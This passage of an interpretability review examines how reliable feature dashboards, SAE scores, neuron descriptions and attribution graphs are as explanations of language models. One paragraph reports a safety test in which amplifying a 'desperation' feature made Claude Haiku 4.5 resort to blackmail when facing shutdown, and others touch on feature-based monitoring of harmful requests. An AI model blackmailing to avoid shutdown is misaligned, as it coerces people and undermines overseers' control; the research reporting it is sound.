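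Geng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between planted and learned mechanisms. The faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs from the pretrained models and 8.7% of pairs from *InterpBench*, which fits the claim that planted circuits are the easier test. But the difference depends on the method. For EAP-IG the error rate was almost ten times higher on the pretrained models, whereas for subnetwork probing it was slightly lower. The tasks and models also differ, so the gap may not be due to planting alone. A researcher who used only *InterpBench* would have concluded that the score was most reliable for EAP-IG, the method for which it was least reliable on the pretrained models.

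Failing to find a planted mechanism is therefore strong evidence against a method when researchers can explain the failure and show that its cause also exists in ordinary networks. The edge-like heatmaps meet that condition because they appear in ordinary image classifiers as well as in those with planted clues.

Tests with planted circuits also provide little evidence so far about feature dashboards. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on *InterpBench* because each of its networks performs only one task and has too few features for superposition to matter. Korznikov and colleagues planted thousands of overlapping features, but in synthetic activations that did not come from a network. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks that each contain many circuits, which would make the two kinds of test more alike.

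## Does a dashboard show what a feature responds to?

Most of the evidence about feature dashboards comes from comparing a feature's label with more of the feature's behaviour than the dashboard shows. People usually label a feature by looking for what its strongest examples have in common, but those examples are a tiny and extreme sample. If a feature is active on 1% of the 3.1 million tokens behind a Neuronpedia page, it is active on about 31,000 tokens. The top 20 are fewer than one in 1,500 of those activations, and the rest may have much less in common.

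### The same neuron in different datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran into this problem with neurons in BERT's final layer, as described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly and noted any pattern, or shared property, among them. Many neurons seemed to stand for one simple concept within a single dataset, but the same neuron often seemed to stand for something else in another dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

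Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 points for legal content plus 3 points for food. In a collection of court opinions, its top examples would all be legal, and on a recipe website they would all be about food. In a mixed collection, they might all be about restaurants being sued. Each set is consistent, so a researcher who saw only one would have no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences they plotted clustered by dataset, even where activation values were similar. The pattern shared by a neuron's top examples may therefore come partly from the dataset. The researchers distinguish directions that track a concept within one dataset from directions that track it everywhere. They found some evidence that BERT also has the second kind, and they recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

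### Synthesised images

Feature visualisation, which supplied part of the evidence for the curve detectors, doesn't require choosing a dataset because a computer synthesises the image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the synthesised images are unrelated to how a unit (a neuron or channel) responds to photographs.

The researchers started with a trained image classifier that had one unit for feathers and another for donuts. They then trained a small extra classifier to tell photographs from synthesised images. This is easy because synthesis starts from random noise and the resulting images never look much like photographs. They added a unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is synthesised. Feature visualisation of the new unit produces a donut, although the unit doesn't respond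 to donuts in photographs. By applying the same method throughout the last layer, the researchers could shuffle all its visualisations or replace them with the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no extra classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive below that higher level. When they did this in another network, all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

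An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested one that nobody had manipulated. They synthesised an image for each class in the last layer of Inception-V1 and fed it back through the network. If the image for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity in activations so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to photographs of the same class rose only in the last third.

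Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is good for the units they tested, which were in the last layer. They chose that layer because its units have a known function. The result doesn't directly apply to the curve detectors, which are in an early layer and passed six other tests.

They also proved a limit on what any such image can guarantee. Their theory gives the user more than a picture, namely the exact inputs at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and both values. The user then has to predict the activation on a new input. Two small functions illustrate the difficulty, with x and y between 0 and 1:

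f = 0.8x + 0.2y  
g = 0.2x + 0.8y

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 when x and y are 1, and their minimum of 0 when x and y are 0, so their visualisations are identical. But when x = 1 and y = 0, f is 0.8 and g is 0.2, so the user can't tell from the visualisations whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof covers neural networks in general, including trained ones, and several much simpler kinds of function. The user can always predict the exact value only for constants and straight-line functions of a single input. If the user knows that the activation changes slowly enough as the input changes, they can at least tell whether it is nearer the top or the bottom.

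This result concerns what visualisations can guarantee, and it doesn't establish how often people's predictions from real visualisations are right. It doesn't apply to someone who also knows the unit's weights or has seen its response to many photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples, though they note that other researchers have manipulated dataset examples too. Even without manipulation, a list of top examples has a similar limitation, because it shows what activates a feature most strongly but little about the rest of the feature's range.

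### A feature whose whole response is visible

Ameisen and colleagues could test addition features on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, because there are only 10,000. They ran the model on all of them and plotted each feature's activation on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature that responds when the first number ends in 6 appears as ten parallel lines. A feature that responds to totals of about 90 appears as a diagonal band.

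The grids showed that the researchers had mislabelled some features when they relied on dataset examples. They had labelled one "sum ends in 5", but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, so no number of top examples could have shown that the label was wrong. The error appears only in cases like 32 + 43, where the sum ends in 5 but the feature doesn't activate, and a dashboard doesn't display texts on which a feature is inactive.

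Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and a feature that fires for 6 + 9 in either order covers 200 of them. The wrong label, "ends in 5", therefore has perfect precision, meaning that all the feature's activations fit it. But its sensitivity, the proportion of fitting inputs on which the feature fires, is only 20%.

Even this grid is complete only for sums written in one format, so a feature that appears to respond only to arithmetic may also be active in ordinary prose.

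### Features that miss matching text

Outside arithmetic, nobody can list every text that fits a label, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts. For each SAE feature, they collected 15 short snippets that activated it, the ten strongest and five sampled from the rest with a preference for stronger activation. GPT-4.1-mini read the snippets and wrote ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the proportion of these new texts that activate it. The researchers left out written labels so that a bad label couldn't make a good feature look insensitive.

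They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most two. These features' dashboards could look excellent because the examples shared a meaning.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the imitations that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

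A model may distinguish between texts that look alike to a person. Someone shown 36 + 59 and 16 + 79 might well accept 32 + 43 as another example of the same kind, even if the feature responds only to sums whose last digits are 6 and 9. So low sensitivity could mean that a feature fires on an arbitrary subset of the relevant texts, or that it follows a narrower rule that people don't notice. In both cases the label is too broad. This matters most for monitoring, because if a "harmful request" feature didn't fire, that would be poor evidence that the request is harmless.

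One known cause is feature absorption. Training penalises an SAE for having many features active at once, so an SAE with a feature for algebra can reduce the penalty by keeping its more general mathematics feature off on algebra. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, across seven types of SAE.

About 6% of the high-scoring features failed on at least half of the new texts. That isn't an estimate for the whole SAE, because the researchers kept only 2,061 of 10,000 features, dropping those that were too rare or that didn't reliably fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They say this filtering may have favoured simpler features.

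### How far a score depends on the procedure

A feature can have a high interpretability score and low sensitivity because of how the usual tests work. In detection, a common test, a language model reads the feature's label and tries to tell texts that strongly activate the feature from random ones. The label "Sum ends in 5" would do very well because random text contains few sums, and so rarely includes the cases that would show where the label fails.

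The scores are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models and then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time, and about 0 if the differences between features don't persist from one run to the next. (Estimates from real data can fall slightly below 0.) The table gives results for detection and for simulation, in which the language model predicts the activation on every token. The first number in each pair is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

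| What changed | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| The random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 |

The second row is the most worrying. Drawing different examples from the same collection shouldn't affect how interpretable a feature is, yet it nearly erased the differences between features. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The first row is harder to interpret, because a feature that specialises in encyclopedia articles should score differently on computer code. But the scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

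The type of SAE accounted for little of the variation. For simulation on Pythia, it accounted for less than 7%, while the random draw accounted for 59%. If two papers report different scores for two kinds of SAE, the difference may therefore come from the papers' procedures.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The average can be this steady even when individual scores are unstable, because SAEBench averages over many features and their individual errors largely cancel out. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages could stay fairly steady while the ranking of individual features changed. A reader looking at one dashboard has to rely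 on an individual score, which is less stable than the average.

Even the steady average helps little in choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions that differed in a single setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the versions more clearly than chance would, and the automated interpretability score was not one of them. Two other tests, which measure what happens when researchers remove the features most relevant to a concept, had a worse problem. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

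Chanin checked several of the tests against synthetic activations with known features. The automated interpretability score can't be checked this way because it needs real text for a language model to read, so its steadiness doesn't prove that it measures the right thing. SAEs trained on random networks can also get high average scores.

### What the promoted tokens add

A dashboard also lists the output tokens that a feature promotes, which might help show what the feature is for. In *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, which again presents its results as lab-meeting remarks, Anthropic describes two features that both look like "green". Their strongest examples are about the colour green in computer code, their promoted tokens are almost all words for green, and both are active when someone asks a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red",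 while suppressing the other has no effect.

The two features connect to different later features. The ineffective one leads to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages. The effective one leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore predicted that the first feature would matter when the model was asked for a colour's hex code. When they asked for the hex code of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

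They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means the model always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
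| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given the usual contents of a dashboard. This is partly because the researchers deliberately chose features whose dashboards looked alike. The test was also small, with only ten groups. The promoted tokens may well be more informative for a feature with no close double. But large SAEs and transcoders often contain families of similar features, and for these the list of promoted tokens appears to add little.

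The same problem came up in a safety test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Several features appeared to be about desperation. Amplifying one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. That feature was the only one whose later connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

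Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who built ADAG to label attribution graphs automatically, note that top examples and promoted tokens both describe what happens near the token on which a feature fires, though the cause or effect may be much farther away. They traced the activations of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B back to the input and found that the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. A short snippet around the highlighted word may therefore omit what made the neuron fire.

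### Reading neurons directly

Part of the uncertainty about an SAE feature comes from the SAE, which may have learned a direction that the model doesn't use. Neurons are part of the model, but researchers largely gave up on them because each neuron's examples seemed to be a mix of unrelated things and because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had found, a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. Several groups argued in late 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

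Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that, by its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model were interpretable. The gap reflects better models and tools, but the two projects applied different standards.

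The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. One audit tool listed a second job for this neuron as unrelated, but that job was predicting the word "boat". The tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise because neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

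That history helps explain an odd set of examples, but a chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so "related" becomes a loose term. Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

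*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Cammarata's group, relies less on judgements of relatedness. AI agents experimented on neurons in a newer Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Random text is an easy comparison, because "sum ends in 5" would pass it. Writing new text is a better test, because text based on a wrong description would often fail to make the neuron fire, but it doesn't show how often the neuron ignores text that fits the description.

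Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Their descriptions work best for strong activations, which they say account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they were studying, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that the share of neurons a model needs varies a good deal. To stay within the same 2.9%, the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token and the smallest 37.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In such models, a description that fits only the top few per cent of activations leaves out many that the model needs.

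Shone and Dunlap measured what a neuron adds to the model's running computation when it fires, which is different from what Cammarata measured. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that averages over many positions in text to estimate what an internal activation will lead the model to output. Their finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once is therefore compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs.

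One of their neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The examples on a dashboard would look like a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, and the neuron's automated description doesn't mention John, even though the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. But "John" would also be an incomplete label, because it doesn't describe when the neuron fires.

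The reading of the output can also be wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the J-lens average, and described an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used both kinds of evidence to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. They considered the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, its automated description and what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

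## Do the arrows in an attribution graph hold in the original model?

Unlike a feature dashboard, an attribution graph has arrows, each representing a claim that one feature raised or lowered another. An arrow can be wrong even if every label is right. Researchers calculate the arrows in a replacement model, so an arrow can be correct there and have no counterpart in the original. To check an arrow, they have to change something in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

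### How researchers calculate an arrow

Each layer of a language model reads from a running total of what the earlier layers have computed, and adds its own output to that total. An ordinary transcoder imitates the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the running total at one layer but can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitated output at layer ℓ is

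ŷ(ℓ) = the sum of aᵢ · dᵢ(ℓ) over every feature i in layers up to ℓ

where aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ(ℓ) is the direction it adds at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the original ones, plus a penalty on the features' activity.

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter, because models often amplify the same concept in layer after layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

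If researchers simply replace the real outputs with the imitated ones, errors accumulate from layer to layer. The resulting model matched the original 18-layer model's most likely next token half the time. The test was fairly hard because the team kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

For a graph of a particular prompt, they correct each imitated output by adding whatever it lacks:

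original output = imitated output + (original output − imitated output)

This equation holds however poorly the transcoder imitates the original. Even if its features never fired, the match would be exact, and the graph would contain error nodes and no features. The match is exact because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so it is not evidence that the features or the mechanism are right.

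Besides the attention pattern, which sets how much each position in the text takes from each earlier one, the researchers hold fixed the factors by which the model rescales its activations between layers. A feature's input is then a simple sum over earlier nodes, and the arrow from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w(s → t) adds up every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes on which attention carries information to a later word.

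Suppose a feature receives arrows of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and an error node contributes −0.4. Its input is exactly 2.7, and it fires if that exceeds its threshold. The arrows fully account for the input in this one run. They can also be used to predict that the input would fall to 1.2 if the first source's activation fell from 3 to 0. But in the original model, that change could also redirect attention, alter the rescaling, or affect whatever the error node stands for.

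The graph is still too large to read, so the researchers rank its nodes by influence. They ignore the signs of the arrows' weights, rescale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply them along each path. If a token supplies 0.5 of a feature's input and the feature supplies 0.4 of the output's, that path has a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the arrows that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

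This cutoff is arbitrary, as the researchers say, and it changes the graph considerably. For a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", the default cutoff left 55 nodes, a looser one left 236 and a stricter one left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to influential nodes comes from sources still in the graph, was 0.70 at the default, 0.87 at the looser cutoff and 0.58 at the stricter one.

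The last step is to group features by hand into "supernodes", the boxes of the published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain. The diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. A diagram with six boxes may therefore show the interesting steps correctly but omit others that the model needs to produce the answer.

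### Two routes to 95

The addition 36 + 59 is the clearest test case. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, information about the two numbers follows parallel pathways. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. In the others, features for the numbers' approximate sizes lead to a feature for totals near 92. A total near 92 that ends in 5 is most likely 95, and the pathways meet in features that promote that answer.

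The feature for the pair of digits looks like an unnecessary detour, but a short calculation shows that something like it has to exist. Suppose a feature adds up a contribution f from the first number and a contribution g from the second, and fires when the total is positive. For it to recognise sums equal to 5, it has to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) must be positive. Rearranging the four terms gives

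[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

The right-hand side must also be positive, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can recognise a sum in a single step of this kind. The same limit applies to the model's own neurons, so this is one of the few parts of the graph supported by the original model's architecture as well as by the transcoder.

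To test the pathways, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6", which changed the answer to 98, suppressed the whole final-digit pathway and left the feature for totals near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features suppressed the magnitude pathways but not the final-digit one. These results are good evidence that the model handles the two kinds of information separately.

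Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, which also fits separate pathways because the answer stayed in the nineties. But only the 98 fits the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. The graph evidently shows which features affect the final digit, but not what the digit becomes when someone changes them. Reversing the feature for the pair of digits had a less specific effect, spreading the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

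Some successful predictions in such a test are more informative than others. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, which excites C, then suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment adds the same direction, through the same fixed weights, that the researchers used to calculate the arrow from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the real test is whether C and the output also change as expected. For 36 + 59, these are the sum features and the final answer.

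They also chose the layers and strength of each change. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In the acronym graph, reversing the feature for "say A in the second position" did little, and only a reversal at five times the strength clearly affected the output. The largest of several effects will usually overstate the typical one. Choosing the layers and strength on some prompts and reporting the effect on others would avoid this.

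The test is still partly independent of the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a graph primarily explains the substitute, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful. But the answer 98 came from the original model, and if the substitute had badly misrepresented the computation, the predicted effects would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld add that this result reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

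### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement between the two models more broadly. Their results measure different things, and none is the probability that a given arrow is correct.

| Measurement | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | 50% | The uncorrected replacement model's most likely next token with the original's |
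| Completeness score | 0.80 | Input to influential nodes from features and tokens with all their input, including errors |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | Influence traceable from the prompt to the output through features with all influence on the output |
| Spearman correlation | 0.72 | The graph's ranking of influences between features with the effects of ablation in the original |
| Cosine similarity | about 0.8 | The direction of change in the two models, one layer after the same disturbance |

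The completeness and replacement scores in the table come from one example graph, for a sentence ending "available via telephone". On this sentence, ordinary transcoders scored almost as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Errors can enter at each step, so they accumulate over longer paths. If 80% of the input at every step comes from known sources, then 64% (0.8²) of the strength of a two-step path is free of errors, compared with 41% (0.8⁴) for a four-step path.

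The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between arrow strength and effect size was 0.72, so stronger arrows usually went with stronger effects. In a related test, a feature's influence predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct arrow to the output did.

However, both sides of the 0.72 comparison leave out signs, so a graph that showed every feature suppressing what it actually excites would have scored the same. Some of the agreement may also come from direct effects, which the experiment is almost certain to confirm. The addition experiments checked signs, but on far fewer arrows.

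To test the replacement model as a whole, the researchers disturbed both models in the same way and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the similarity was about 0.8. Even with the best possible scaling, a prediction with that similarity has an error of 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the change. The measured error was about 40%, and it grew with every further layer. The predicted direction became less accurate gradually, but the predicted size could be far off, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling factors are part of the cause.

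These measurements look worse than the published case studies, where most interventions worked. One likely reason is that the case studies were less demanding tests. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and checked whether other groups and the output moved in the right direction. The graph also makes much finer predictions, about how any feature at any layer affects any other. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but could be much improved at finer levels.

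The next-token agreement, the two graph scores and the cosine similarity all come from the 18-layer model. The published addition graph is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The figures in the table may therefore make the Haiku graphs look more accurate than they are.

### Large weights with no useful effect

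An attribution graph describes only one prompt. The direct part of the weight between two features is the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could use these weights to map a general circuit. In practice, many of the largest weights connect features that never work together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled connections in the 18-layer model and looked at weights so large that only about one in a million exceeded them. A significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

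The cause is probably interference between features with overlapping directions, which produces connections that training never selected for. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) demonstrated this by training a single-layer transformer and measuring whether particular weights improved or worsened its predictions.

Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It has about a thousandth of the effect of the token's most effective weights, because the rest of the model suppresses "utions".

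The model predicts the correct answer, "E", because all three routes score it fairly highly, although none scores it highest. The direct route from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". Someone who drew only the strongest arrow on each route would therefore leave out the correct answer.

Large weights can also cancel out. In the same model, one feature fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two add up to a roughly constant amount. The direct weights alone would therefore misleadingly suggest that the feature tracks position. Negative weights from other kinds of blank space matter more, because they stop the feature from firing there.

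Turner and colleagues say avoiding interference was the original reason for drawing graphs one prompt at a time. An inactive source has an activation of zero, so its arrow is zero however large the weight. Reading the general weights, which don't depend on the prompt, would require another filter. Ranking them by their effect on the output works much better than ranking them by size. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, a unit of information. But nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a model with one layer. They suspect progress will require a better set of features rather than a better filter.

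### What the graph leaves out

Because the researchers fix the attention pattern, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote the word. The model may have attended to the earlier "Sally" because of an induction head, which finds the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. The graph omits this mechanism, which researchers had already worked out in much smaller models.

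In that case a reader can guess the missing step. It is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model correctly answers B, for 1945, and the graph traces the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It doesn't show what led the model to B rather than another option. When the researchers investigated by hand, they found three features that appear to fire on correct options, and they confirmed through interventions that these were crucial. Someone with only the graph might have concluded that the model just copied a letter. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

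The researchers also held attention fixed in the follow-up interventions. So if suppressing a feature would normally shift the model's attention to a different word, neither the graph nor the interventions can show that shift.

One proposal is to explain attention by pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that might supply it. Each pair would have a score for how much it increases or decreases attention between the two positions. But with about 100 active features at each position, every two positions have 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, and the scores differ for each attention head. Several heads may also share a task, so explaining any one of them alone could mislead. The team suggested training sparse features for attention layers too, and called explaining attention one of the most important problems for future work.

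An attribution graph also leaves out inactive features, but a model may answer as it does because something has switched a feature off. Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress its "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes something up about an unfamiliar person, we have to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works if someone already suspects which comparison matters, but otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

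Attribution graphs show their reconstruction errors as error nodes. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The graph failed to explain the refusal, but a reader can see where the explanation stops. Graphs do not mark the missing attention or the silent features in this way.

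### Shortcuts in the replacement model

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output perfectly but compute it differently from the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), which Anthropic published as preliminary work, gives a small example. The original layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It processes each number separately, so an ideal transcoder would have two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values.

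Olah then repeated one input, a list with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, throughout the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature just for that list, though the original layer has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favours the extra feature because it lets the transcoder handle the repeated input with one active feature instead of three.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the extra feature is

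f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and it adds f to each of the first three outputs, with no other feature active. For the repeated input, f = 1 and the outputs are 1, 1, 1, as they should be. If someone lowers the first number to 0.9, the original layer gives 0.9, 1, 1, but the transcoder gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. An attribution graph for the repeated input would have arrows from each of the three numbers to all three outputs, although in the original each number affects only its own. Reconstruction error would give no warning.

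Olah also tried training the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. This removed the extra feature in the toy model. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these small changes.

Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to take such shortcuts because they can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a small network wired by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network's first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever fired. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph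 built from them would show one step instead of the network's two.

The penalty used in training encourages this. It depends on a feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of all the directions it writes. If a feature writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, their combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If four separate features each wrote one of those directions, their lengths would add up to 4. So once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating a separate feature in each of them.

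The network could easily memorise its 16 possible inputs, but memorisation may not be easy in a large model. The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders for separate layers had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model completes a well-known software licence. The model seemed to combine general features for lists of verbs with some memorised details when studied with separate transcoders, whereas it seemed to rely entirely on memory when studied with a cross-layer one. Changing the verb features altered the ending of the predicted verb in both the real licence and an invented one, which favours the first explanation. But nobody knows the true mechanism, so the researchers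 accept that the cross-layer explanation could be right.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case. In the longer Copenhagen graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph left this out. But their measurements don't show that separate transcoders are more faithful overall. Cross-layer and separate transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities after a disturbance, and errors in the largest separate transcoders grew slightly faster with depth.

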